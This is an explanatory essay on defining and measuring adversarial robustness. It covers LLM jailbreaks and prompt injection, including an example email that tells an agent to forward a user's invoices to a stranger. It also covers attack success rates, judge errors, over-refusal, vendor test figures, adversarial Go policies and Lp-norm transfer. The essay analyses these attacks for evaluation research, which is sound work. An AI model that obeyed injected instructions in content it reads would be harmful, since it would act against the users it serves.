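Chat model: for every u in U: f(u) is not in H

B(x) is the permitted set around the reference input x, and y is the correct label. U is the set of all inputs an attacker can send, and H is the set of forbidden outputs. The second line contains no reference input, distance or correct answer. Chat models choose their words partly at random, so a usable version requires that, for every u in U, the probability that f(u) falls in H is at most α.

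Stability alone is a poor definition of robustness for chat models, because a model can be consistently harmful. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) starts from a general formula for robustness, the furthest that any permitted change can move a model's output. A model that explains how to build explosives however the request is worded gets a perfect score, because its output doesn't move. *Robustness in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Mishra, 2025) defines robustness broadly enough to cover both consistent answers to reworded questions and resistance to malicious instructions. A model can have either without the other, so one score for both would be hard to interpret.

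### Jailbreaks and injected instructions

A jailbreak is an input that bypasses a model's safeguards and makes it produce harmful content. The attacker is the user. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads while working for a user, who is usually the victim.

Prompt injection matters most for agents, which are language models connected to software that lets them take actions such as sending emails or buying things. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the day's emails, and one email contains an instruction to forward the user's invoices to a stranger. The attack succeeds if the agent forwards them. Developers also use the term more widely. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI calls it a direct injection when a user tries to override higher-priority instructions, and an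 indirect injection when the attempt arrives in an email, web page or file.

An evaluator can check whether an attack on an agent succeeded by looking at what the agent did. For example, if the attack was meant to make the agent email invoices to a stranger, the evaluator can check the mail log. Harmful text, by contrast, has to be read and judged. Rando and colleagues accept that the goal of a prompt injection is often clear and directly measurable, but they add that a realistic test needs a working imitation of the agent's software, which is expensive to build. Many studies therefore simulate the environment and fall back on asking a language model whether the attack succeeded.

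Whether an output counts as a failure also depends more on the input for injection than for jailbreaking. Forwarding invoices is correct if the user asked for it and a failure if the instruction came only from the email, so the evaluator still needs the user's real request as a reference. Even for jailbreaks, the input can matter. Rando and colleagues point out that a user can ask a model to repeat harmful text that the user supplied. The output is then in H, but the user has learned nothing new, and few people would count it as a discovery about the model.

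### The argument that the field is not making progress

Rando and colleagues say in their paper's subtitle that adversarial machine learning for language models "Is Not Making Any Progress". Three of their premises concern definitions.

Success is harder to define for an attack on a chat model than for one on an image classifier. A program can check whether a classifier's label is wrong, but there is no formal definition of a "harmful" reply. Early studies searched the reply for fixed phrases. Later ones used another language model as the judge, so a reply counted as harmful if that model classified it as harmful.

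The next premise is that the attacker is limited. For images, a limit of 8 steps per pixel was artificial, but it gave every researcher the same problem. No comparable limit exists for a property that must hold for every input. Some studies also let attackers retrain the model or remove parts of it. This makes sense for a language model whose weights are public, because the attacker wants the harmful information and doesn't mind damaging the model's other abilities. It would make no sense for an image classifier, since anyone can retrain one to be wrong.

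Harm is difficult to measure even when people agree on what it is. Someone without training can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work, for example. It is also hard to measure how much a defence reduces a chat model's usefulness, because the model has no single task to test.

They conclude that researchers can no longer tell a good defence from one that nobody has attacked properly. Automatic attacks found worse cases than people did for images, but skilled people still did better than automatic attacks on language models, so an evaluator couldn't just run a program and trust the result. Schwinn and colleagues say researchers have also lost a way to check the attacks themselves. With an image classifier, they used to remove the limit on how much an attack could change the picture, since an attacker who may replace the whole picture should always win. If the attack still failed,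 something was wrong with the test. Attacks on language models have no such limit to begin with and still often failed without a lot of manual work, so this check no longer catches a faulty test.

Rando and colleagues record several replies, one of which is that the field has moved from toy problems to real ones. Researchers could have invented a toy version of jailbreaking, such as one where the attacker could add only a short prefix of fixed length, but they mostly chose not to. On this view, the problems were always this hard, but restricting attacks to small pixel changes made the difficulty harder to see.

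Another reply is that forbidding an output may be easier than always being right. An image classifier must call guacamole "guacamole" but never call a cat "guacamole", so whether the label is allowed depends on the image, whereas a chat model only has to avoid certain content in every context. Rando and colleagues answer that the same information can take many forms, and that an attacker can split a harmful request into questions that each look innocent. Their answer seems right to me for information, since no list of forbidden sentences would cover every form, but only partly right for agents, where the forbidden thing may be a single action that software can block outright.

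The most important reply for measurement is that newer models are harder to attack. OpenAI, for example, describes its GPT-6 Astra model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer interactions. Rando and colleagues grant that newer models may fail less often on average, but they think the field has "barely improved" on security in the worst case. Deciding between these views requires measurements, which depend on how many attempts the attacker gets, who judges the model's responses and how much each attempt costs.

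### One attempt or a hundred

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% over 10 attempts and 63% over 100. A developer could correctly report either 1% or 63% for the same model, so an attack success rate is nearly meaningless without the number of attempts.

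Real attempts are rarely independent, so the rate for one attempt isn't a reliable basis for calculating the long-run figure. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a prompt-injection benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The middle column here shows the formula's result for the measured one-attempt rate.

| Attempts | If attempts were independent | Measured, Claude Opus 4.5 |
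|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The gap probably arises because some targets are much harder than others. If an attacker makes ten attempts at each of ten test scenarios and succeeds ten times in total, the rate per attempt is 10%. The rate per scenario, which counts a scenario as broken after one success, is 10% if all the successes fall in one scenario but 100% if there is one in each. A company whose agent faces the same attacker every day should care more about the rate per scenario.

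### When the judge is wrong

Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to 1% of attacks. A judge catches all of these but also flags 5% of the harmless replies. The reported rate is:

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0595

The reported rate is about 6%, and five in every six flagged replies are harmless. A model ten times as safe, with a true rate of 0.1%, would have a reported rate of 5.1%. The models' true rates differ tenfold, but their reported rates differ by less than one percentage point.

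An evaluator who knows the judge's error rate can correct for it, but when harmful replies are rare, a small mistake in that error rate can change the result a lot. If the judge flags 4% of harmless replies instead of 5%, the same reported 5.95% implies a true rate of about 2% instead of 1%.

Repeated attempts make the judge's errors matter more, because many attacks stop at the first reply the judge flags as harmful. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies, independently each time, a model that never produces anything harmful will appear to fail within ten attempts about 40% of the time.

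Judges also err in ways that don't average out. Rando and colleagues note that many judges count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success for the attacker, even if its content is useless. An attacker can also fool the judge. And if a defence filters replies with a model similar to the judge, the two will miss the same harmful replies, and the defence will look nearly perfect. Schwinn and colleagues cite studies from 2024 in which model judges were often only slightly more accurate than guessing.

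An accurate judge can still measure something other than robustness. Schwinn and colleagues give the example of benchmarks that count copying protected text as a failure. Some developers never trained their models to avoid this, and those models may copy text even when no one is attacking them. The benchmark then counts a difference in the developers' policies as a difference in robustness. Schwinn and colleagues recommend scoring each type of harm separately.

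### What an attack costs

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) object in *Risk Under Pressure* that counting attempts treats them all as equal, although one attempt can take far more computation than another. They compare two imaginary models, one that complies on the first attempt and one that complies on the tenth. Both have an attack success rate of 100% over ten attempts, though the second takes the attacker ten times as much effort.

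They measure effort in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Running a model with N parameters on L tokens (words or parts of words) takes about 2NL of them. For each attack, they plot the average computation spent per request against the share of harmful requests that have succeeded, and find the computation at which that share first reaches half.

The experiment used three attacks, with up to ten attempts each. The gradient attack uses the model's internals and tests 128 candidate changes at every step. The template attack inserts the request into ready-made text. In the third, another language model revises the request after each failure. The table covers the first two attacks on a benchmark of 200 harmful requests and gives computation in trillions of operations.

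| Model | Gradient attack: success | Computation to reach 50% | Template attack: success | Computation to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 99% | 20.0 | 99% | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 73% | 399.7 | 94% | 22.8 |
| Tulu 3, after its first stage of fine-tuning | 31% | Never | 50% | 52.4 |
| Tulu 3, final version | 54% | 503.6 | 90% | 25.7 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 36% | Never | 86% | 21.2 |
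| The same model with extra safety training | 67% | 189.0 | 83% | 24.5 |

The gradient attack takes 20 times as much effort on the larger Qwen2.5 model as on the smaller one, but the template attack takes less than three times as much. An attacker who can choose will use the template, so most of the extra protection against the gradient attack is of little use. Extra safety training made the Qwen3 model somewhat harder to break with templates and considerably easier to break with gradients. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute this to training on attacks in ordinary language, which look nothing like the text that a gradient search produces.

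The totals are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how much computation an attack needs. By the paper's formula, its judge uses about 32 trillion operations to read one reply, more than several of the totals in the table, so those totals seem to leave out the judge. The study also used small models and no adaptive attacks. Its judge, an 8-billion-parameter model, checked every attempt, so the judge's false alarms could accumulate in the way described above. Computation is also a poor measure of effort when a skilled person spends an afternoon working out a single message.

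### Refusing everything

A model that refuses every request never produces a forbidden output, so it satisfies the definition, just as a classifier that always answers "cat" satisfies a definition based on stability. A jailbreak score therefore needs to be reported with the share of harmless requests that the model refuses.

That share can matter a great deal even when it is small. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and a filter blocks 99% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones. The filter would block 990 harmful requests and 19,980 harmless ones, so about 95% of the requests it blocked would be harmless.

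Developers make this trade openly. Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on pre-release tests, that it temporarily chose a wider safety margin against cybersecurity jailbreaks while it works to reduce false alarms. It also tested the model as an agent without the extra safeguards it uses in production. Of the models it compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with harmless and dual-use security tasks but refused malicious requests least often, so either result alone would give a misleading picture of the model.

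Robustness depends on the whole system as well as the model. In September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that release, Fable 5.1 has safeguards against certain biological and cybersecurity tasks that go beyond those of Mythos 5.1. A jailbreak score for one form is therefore weak evidence of how robust the other is.

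An agent that ignores every document is the equivalent of a chat model that refuses every request. It is immune to hidden instructions but can't summarise an email, so an evaluator also has to report how often an agent completes the user's task.

### What developers reported in 2026

Anthropic's reports now break down prompt-injection test results by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. VentureBeat compiled the figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and did the same in May for Claude Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers Claude Opus 5, released in July.

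| Model and test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, web browser, no safeguards | Rate per attempt | 31.5% |
| Opus 4.8, web browser, with safeguards | Rate per attempt | 0.5% |
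| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan's general test | 15 | 2.0% |

Opus 4.6 appears in this table with 0% and with 78.6%, in both cases without safeguards and after 200 attempts. The only difference is where the agent was working, so no single figure could describe the model's robustness.

Attacks on Opus 5 also had a success rate of zero in a browser test with 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the situations a browser agent meets, that result would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%. Attackers, however, look for untested scenarios rather than choosing at random. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5, released in September, did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test, but warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow certain malicious instructions.

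OpenAI instead reports the share of attacks that fail. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's April report on GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks in one setting. By August, OpenAI was using GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find new attacks. TechRepublic reports that GPT-Red's direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time and its indirect attacks 3.77%. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol robustness scores of 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection, meaning that 0.01% and 2.87% of attacks succeeded. TechRepublic cautions that such percentages count successful attempts in OpenAI's test environments and don't give the probability of a breach in real use.

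An attacker's ability to adapt can matter more than any of these differences. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Nasr and others designed attacks for 12 published defences and broke them more than 90% of the time, although the original tests had reported failure rates near zero. Anthropic's reports now have a section on adaptive attackers, which covers a live programme that pays people for successful attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separates fixed jailbreak tests from those that run over several turns.

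These results weaken the claim that there has been no progress. On Gray Swan's general test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell by almost two-thirds from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. Rando and colleagues' premise about defining success is also weakest for prompt injection, because an evaluator can check what the agent did. But their distinction between average and worst case still applies, because a 2% success rate after 15 attempts doesn't show what a patient attacker could do with 1,500. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

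### Legal moves that beat a superhuman Go program

The board game Go removes most of the difficulties with definitions. The rules fix which moves an attacker may make, and the final score decides who won, so there is no need for a judge. There is also nothing to perturb. An opponent doesn't alter a position that the program would otherwise have handled well, but simply plays a game. Robustness then means the win rate against the worst opponent:

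min over π in Π of P(V beats π)

V is the program under test, π is an opponent's strategy, and Π is the set of all strategies that follow the rules. A player's rating, by contrast, summarises results against the opponents they have faced.

Even perfect play wouldn't score 100% on this measure. Under the usual scoring, a half-point prevents draws, so one colour can always force a win. A program that plays both colours equally often can therefore guarantee at most 50%. Losing to a weak player, unlike losing to a stronger one, is a sign of a defect.

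Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained such an opponent in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, and was rewarded for winning. Their first successful attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which lost the game under a strict scoring rule for computers. Critics objected that human players would have scored the same position as a win for KataGo. So even in a game with written rules, people disagreed about whether the attack was valid.

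A later attacker avoided the objection. It led KataGo to build a large group of stones in a ring, and KataGo did not respond to the threat to the group until it was too late to save it. This attacker won more than 97% of games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, although human amateurs could easily beat the researchers' attacking programs. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help during play.

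In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences by training a new attacker against each defended program.

| Defence | Win rate of the new attacker |
|---|---|
| Adding positions from known attacks to the training | 91% |
| Repeated rounds of training against new attackers | 81% |
| A different type of neural network, trained from scratch | 78% |

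Some of the defended programs could beat the old attackers, so they would have passed a robustness test that used a fixed list of attacks. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the same ring of stones. The programs had learned to resist particular versions of the trick but not the general lesson, which a human player can grasp from an explanation.

Rando and colleagues recommend that researchers who want scientific understanding work on formal, well-defined problems. Go is about as well defined as a problem can be, and defences for Go programs still failed. The clear definition did allow the failure to be measured without dispute. Like any result from an attack, though, these win rates give only an upper bound on robustness.

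## Whether robustness under one definition carries over to another

Some of the defended Go programs could beat the old attackers but lost to new ones that followed the same rules. Nothing in logic prevents this. If no member of a permitted set B fools a model, no member of a smaller set A inside B fools it either, but nothing follows about inputs outside B:

if A ⊆ B, then robust on B implies robust on A

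Suppose every input change allowed under definition A is also allowed under definition B, and both use the same criterion for a wrong answer. A model that is robust under B is then robust under A, and a model that fails under A also fails under B. If the two sets of changes overlap but neither contains the other, robustness on one guarantees robustness only on the changes they share. Robustness to the remaining changes has to be tested by experiment.

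### Tests that are too wide or too narrow

The set of changes a test permits rarely matches the set of valid changes that an attacker could make or that could arise in the real world.

If a test covers every change in the real threat but also includes invalid ones, failures on the invalid changes count against the model, which looks weaker than it is. Suppose valid changes can fool a model on 30 of 100 inputs, and invalid changes can fool it on another 20. Its true robust accuracy is 70%, but the test gives 50%.

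If the test is instead the small circle and the real threat is the large one, the test misses the failures in the ring, and the model looks stronger than it is. If the small circle contains failures for only 10 of the 30 vulnerable inputs, the model scores 90% on the test.

The model can also look more robust than it is when an attack searches too widely. Suppose the attack searches the whole large circle of the first drawing and stops at the first failure it finds. If it stops in the ring on 25 of the 30 vulnerable inputs, the evaluator discards those 25 results as invalid and records only five successes, which gives a robust accuracy of 95%. The loan networks in TabularBench kept their full accuracy in this way against attacks that ignored the rules of the data.

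A mismatched test can still be useful. A low score on a set that is too narrow suggests that the model is also weak against the wider threat, and a high score on a set that is too wide usually suggests that it is robust to the narrower one. The exception is a model that scores well because it ignores changes of meaning, like the certified network that kept answering "3" for some pictures of a 5.

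### From one distance to another

The usual CIFAR-10 budgets are 8/255 in L∞, 0.5 in L2 and 12 in L1, the sum of all the changes. The L∞ and L1 budgets each allow changes that the other forbids. The L1 budget lets an attacker turn four black pixels white, which is far over the L∞ limit. The L∞ budget allows all 3,072 colour values to change by 8/255, which adds up to about 96, eight times the L1 budget.

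In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single ℓp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2021) tested a network trained only against L∞ attacks. It kept 48.1% accuracy under L∞ attack and 59.8% under L2, but only 7.7% under L1. Its union accuracy, the share of pictures on which it withstood all three attacks, was also 7.7%. Union accuracy can't exceed the lowest of the three separate scores.

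They then trained the network for three more passes through the data, alternating between L1 and L∞ attacks. Accuracy under L1 attack rose to 48.7% and union accuracy to 42.2%. Accuracy fell by about four points under L∞ attack and one point on unaltered pictures.

Accuracy under L2 attack also rose, to 68.1%, although the extra training included no L2 attacks. Four methods that did include them reached between 67.0% and 68.4%. A linear classifier shows why this might happen. Its L∞ margin is its score divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values, and its L1 margin is the score divided by the largest weight. The sum of the squared weights is at most the product of those two divisors, so:

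L2 margin ≥ √(L1 margin × L∞ margin)

With an L1 margin of 12 and an L∞ margin of 8/255, the L2 margin is at least 0.61, which covers the usual budget of 0.5. Croce and Hein conjecture that something similar holds approximately for neural networks. The argument does not cover larger L2 budgets. Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, raised the L2 budget to 1.5. At that budget, a network trained from scratch by alternating between L1 and L∞ attacks had 25.5% accuracy under L2 attack, compared with 35.7% for one that also trained on L2 attacks.

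Jiang and Singh's method reached a union accuracy of 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 network classified 54.7% of the pictures correctly under L∞ attack alone, so adding the L1 and L2 attacks caused errors on only another 1.4%. *S2O* (2026) reports a higher union accuracy than earlier methods at two other combinations of budgets, but *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) describes the gains from training for several threats as limited.

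*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent benchmark for comparing distances, and it tests 30 defended networks under four of them. For each picture, its attacks look for the smallest change that fools the network, which gives a curve of robust accuracy at every budget. A network's score is the area under its curve, as a percentage of the area for an imaginary network that matches the best defence on every picture. The first four rows here show the leading CIFAR-10 network for each distance.

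| Trained against | L0 score | L1 score | L2 score | L∞ score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 72.2 | 17.3 | 19.9 | 13.5 |
| L1 | 63.4 | 81.9 | 73.9 | 43.3 |
| L2 | 50.1 | 64.1 | 82.0 | 54.5 |
| L∞ | 36.0 | 25.5 | 54.2 | 87.7 |
| L1, L2 and L∞ together | 64.6 | 60.0 | 60.4 | 45.6 |

The network that ranks first under L∞ ranks between 13th and 16th of 20 under the other distances. The networks also differ in size and training data, but two in the benchmark share a design and come from the same researchers, so comparing them is fairer. The one trained against L∞ scored 70.7 under L∞ and 24.2 under L1, while the one trained against L2 scored 54.5 under L∞ and 64.1 under L1.

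On ImageNet, three networks ranked near the top under all four distances. This is limited evidence of transfer, because all ten ImageNet networks had been trained against L∞ and each was scored only relative to the others.

Robustness rankings depend on the perturbation budget even when the distance measure is fixed. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 budget, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks moved by at least five places in the ranking. Their attacks all use gradients, so the results may overstate the robustness of a defence that hides its gradients.

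### From chosen changes to natural ones

In 2020 researchers knew how to make networks more robust to artificial noise and to attacks, but not whether this helped with new photographs. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. One of its natural shifts was ImageNetV2, a new test set that researchers had earlier collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. People do about equally well on both test sets, but every network did worse on the new one.

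More accurate networks also tend to do better on new pictures, so Taori and colleagues separated robustness from accuracy. They fitted a trend β to 78 ordinary networks, which predicts accuracy on the new set from accuracy on the old one. Then they defined:

effective robustness = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is network f's accuracy on the original test set and acc₂ is its accuracy under the shift. Suppose network A falls from 80% to 75% and network B from 90% to 76%, while the trend predicts 69% for A and 81% for B. A's effective robustness is then 75 − 69 = +6 points and B's is 76 − 81 = −5 points, although B is still one point more accurate under the shift.

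A network can get a positive value even when it has become worse on both sets, so they added a second measure, relative robustness. This is the change in acc₂ that a robustness method causes in a network. A useful method should improve both measures.

Across the specially trained networks, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to small-distance attacks. Training on much more data was the only method that helped with several natural shifts, though not always. In the best case, it cut the accuracy loss on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

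Later results were more encouraging for large pretrained models than for defences against attacks. *On Robustness in Multimodal Learning* (McKinzie, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes large image-text models as having unprecedented robustness to natural shifts when they classify pictures without further training on the task. Part of this advantage may come from the baseline, because networks trained on ImageNet do especially well on its test set. A model trained on other pictures can therefore lie above their trend without being unusually good at handling change.

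Training such models to resist attacks doesn't seem to add to this advantage. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary CLIP models with versions tuned to resist small pixel changes. The tuned versions scored lower on two tests. They scored 34.17% on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because an older network misclassified them, and 31.6% on objects with misleading written labels stuck to them. The researchers didn't match the groups model for model, so the tuning may not explain the whole difference.

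Artificial tests may still predict natural robustness if they are varied enough. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Laugros and others, which found that results on artificial tests correlated much more strongly with robustness to natural shifts when the tests covered a broad range of changes.

Corruptions and attacks can also give opposite rankings. Jiang and Singh measured the accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks on corrupted pictures and against a group of six attacks that none of the networks had trained on. A network designed to handle corruptions had 91.1% accuracy on the corrupted pictures but 0% against the attacks. A network trained only against L1 attacks had 78.2% and 12.8%, and Jiang and Singh's own network had 75.5% and 26.1%.

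### Training on unrealistic examples

Realistic attacks can be slow to run. One that rewrites a malicious program and checks that it still works takes about 45 seconds per example, compared with 0.002 seconds for an ordinary gradient attack on the program's features. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) asked whether training on examples from fast, unrealistic attacks protects a model against realistic ones. All accuracy figures here are for the model under the realistic attack.

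| Task | No extra training | Trained on unrealistic examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.56% | 19.2% | 43.21% |
| News articles | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% |
| Botnet traffic (Neris data) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Malware | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |

For botnets, the unrealistic examples, which are easier to generate, worked as well as the realistic ones. They helped a little with text and made almost no difference for malware, and using four times as many didn't improve the results for either. The paper's botnet figures are slightly lower in its prose than in its table.

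Much of this is consistent with one attack's permitted changes being a subset of the other's. In the botnet training, both attacks could move a traffic record by an L2 distance of up to 12, but the realistic one also had to obey the rules of network traffic, so the unrealistic attack could make every change the realistic one could. Training against the unrealistic attack still doesn't guarantee protection against the realistic one, because training doesn't make a model robust to every change the attack could make. But here the two attacks also relied mainly on the same feature, the number of bytes sent from one port.

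The malware attacks were not related in this way. The realistic attack changed programs' features far more than the gradient attack did, so most of the examples it produced probably lay outside the set used in training. Using valid training examples was not enough either. Another attack that needed little compute obeyed every rule that Dyrmishi and colleagues had identified for the features, but it altered only a small group of features, and training on its examples left accuracy at 75.75%.

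For text, the unrealistic attack misspelled words ("pKorly executed comedy") and the realistic one, TextFooler, replaced them with synonyms. Almost no altered sentence is permitted under both definitions, so overlap can't explain the partial protection. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that the two attacks shifted the network's internal representations of sentences in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity was 0.88 to 0.97 for the botnet attacks and only 0.39 for the malware attacks.

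Direction can't be the whole explanation, because text and botnets had close similarity values but considerably different levels of protection. Dyrmishi and colleagues add that the synonym attack reached a wider range of sentences than the misspellings did. With only three domains studied, this account is plausible but untested as a general rule.

Which changes are realistic also depends on the threat. A language checker caught 87.4% of the successful misspelling attacks but only 7.31% of TextFooler's, so misspellings are a poor choice for an attacker whose text will pass through a checker. But on a site where people type in a hurry, misspellings are the realistic change. Human raters also doubted that TextFooler preserves meaning, so neither training set fully represented valid attacks.

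### When small-distance robustness is necessary

*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) asserts that a model that fails against a simple one-step gradient attack can't be robust in any meaningful sense. This applies the subset rule in reverse, so it holds only where the wider set of permitted changes includes the small changes that the attack makes. A person who uploads a picture file can make those changes, but a vandal with a sticker can't.

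The rule also applies only to worst-case claims. The network designed for corruptions shows that a model doesn't need to be robust to carefully chosen noise to have good average accuracy in fog.

Even where robustness to small changes is necessary for robustness under a broader definition, improving it may not improve the broader kind. The L∞-trained network that Croce and Hein started with had a union accuracy (the share of inputs classified correctly under every type of attack tested) of only 7.7%, because of L1 attacks. More robustness to L∞ attacks alone would not have raised that figure, and the training that did raise it lowered the network's accuracy under L∞ attacks.

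Some benefits carry over. Taori and colleagues tested networks on short runs of video frames that look alike to people and scored each run by its worst answer. This is the natural shift most like a small-distance attack, and networks trained against such attacks scored on average 6.7 points above the trend on one video set and 4.9 points above it on the other. But the defended networks of one standard design had negative relative robustness, scoring 8.5 and 0.7 points below the undefended version.

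The benefit was clearer on ImageNet-R, which contains sculptures, paintings and other renditions of familiar objects. One network trained against small-distance attacks beat the trend by 22.7 points and its undefended counterpart by 5.7. Small-distance training can therefore help with some larger changes, but the results for ImageNetV2 and CLIP show that it doesn't do so reliably. It also didn't reliably teach text classifiers to handle negation or sarcasm. *RobustBench* (2020) warns that good scores on its leaderboard don't guarantee safety in real use, because small-distance and corruption tests may not represent all realistic threats.

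### What a report must state

*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) credits Carlini and others (2019) with the principle that an evaluation should state the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. To compare evaluations, readers also need to know what counted as an error, which cases were included and whether the attacks were checked for validity.

Scionis and colleagues report a robust accuracy of 66.7% on CIFAR-10 for the top-ranked L∞ model in their benchmark.

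| Fact | What Scionis and colleagues report |
|---|---|
| Permitted set | Every picture within the L∞ budget whose colour values stay between 0 and 1 |
| Error criterion | Any answer other than the original label |
| Budget | 8/255, with up to 12,000 passes through the network per picture |
| Attacker knowledge | Full access to the network and its gradients, but no attack designed for this defence |
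| Cases counted | 1,000 pictures, including those the network misread before any attack |
| Validity check | None reported |

The claim is well specified except for its last row. Human raters checked another network's apparent failures at the same budget and found that a little over a quarter were invalid. Without a similar check here, we don't know what share of the 33.3% counted as failures are real, or in what share of the 66.7% counted as successes the picture's meaning had changed and the network should have changed its answer.

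The figure is also only an upper bound on the network's robust accuracy. AutoAttack brought the same network down to 66.5%, and an adaptive attack might lower it further. Such bounds can be far too high. When AutoAttack's designers tested 49 published defences, they measured a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one, and *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* notes that the drop exceeded 30 percentage points in eight cases.

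A reader can compare the L∞ leader's 66.7% directly with the 67.9% that another network kept in the same benchmark, under the same attacks and budget. The L∞ leader is behind at that budget but ahead when scored over the whole curve, so the choice between the two networks depends on how large a change the user expects. A comparison with the leading RobustBench score of 75.28% is rougher because the attacks are different. The L∞ leader's 7.8% accuracy under L1 attack measures robustness to a different set of permitted changes.

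## Whether one general definition can serve every case

The list of facts that a robustness report should state applies to any kind of model, so one definition might seem able to as well. Whether it can depends partly on why so many definitions exist. Freiesleben and Grote consider three explanations:

- **Different purposes.** Makers of self-driving cars have to worry about attackers. An epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus mostly doesn't.
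- **No shared structure.** "Robustness" may be a vague label for things that have nothing in common.
- **Reducibility.** The word may stand for something that already has a more precise name, such as generalization.

They accept the first explanation and reject the other two.

Different purposes don't explain all the differences between definitions, though. RobustBench adopted its two distances because they were the most studied, and Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing example of a real attacker who had to keep changes invisible. Freiesleben and Grote mention another cause in passing, that the big conferences reward work on narrow applied problems more than work on an overall theory. The history of image benchmarks suggests that this cause matters more than their brief mention implies.

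### A definition that fits almost anything

Freiesleben and Grote answer the second explanation with a shared structure, their four-part definition, which covers cases that researchers usually treat as unrelated. Suppose a hospital uses a model to decide which COVID patients to treat first, and people who distrust algorithms start going elsewhere. The model has then changed its own inputs, and the modifier is the mix of patients. In other cases the target is the explanation that accompanies a decision. The definition also covers a meaning that Tocchetti and colleagues report as the general one in machine learning, in which the inputs don't change and performance must hold up despite errors in the model's parameters.

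The trouble is that a definition this accommodating may settle nothing. It measures how far a target moves from its starting point, and several definitions from earlier sections take that form only after someone chooses the target carefully:

- A sentiment classifier should change its answer when "good" becomes "not good". The target therefore can't be the answer. It has to be whether the answer is correct, and someone has to decide who judges that.
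- A malware detector's score may rise but not fall below the threshold. A distance treats both directions alike, so the target has to be the shortfall below the threshold.
- A Go program has no original game to compare with. The target has to be its win rate, measured from some chosen baseline.

An engineer can make each case fit a general definition, but only by making the choice that researchers disagree about. Freiesleben and Grote partly concede this by leaving the choice of domain to the user.

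The definition also doesn't distinguish useful stability from useless stability. Freiesleben and Grote cite a study of saliency maps, which are meant to show the parts of a picture that a model relied on. Some of these maps stayed much the same when the model changed. By the definition, such a map is robust to changes in the model, but it can't be explaining the model. Freiesleben and Grote accept that this kind of robustness is a bad sign.

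The definition helps show when two claims don't conflict. For example, a network can be robust to corruptions and still fail under attack, because the two claims cover different domains. But a buyer can't tell from the definition which domain to care about.

### Robustness and its neighbours

The third explanation fails, according to Freiesleben and Grote, because none of the obvious substitutes covers the same ground.

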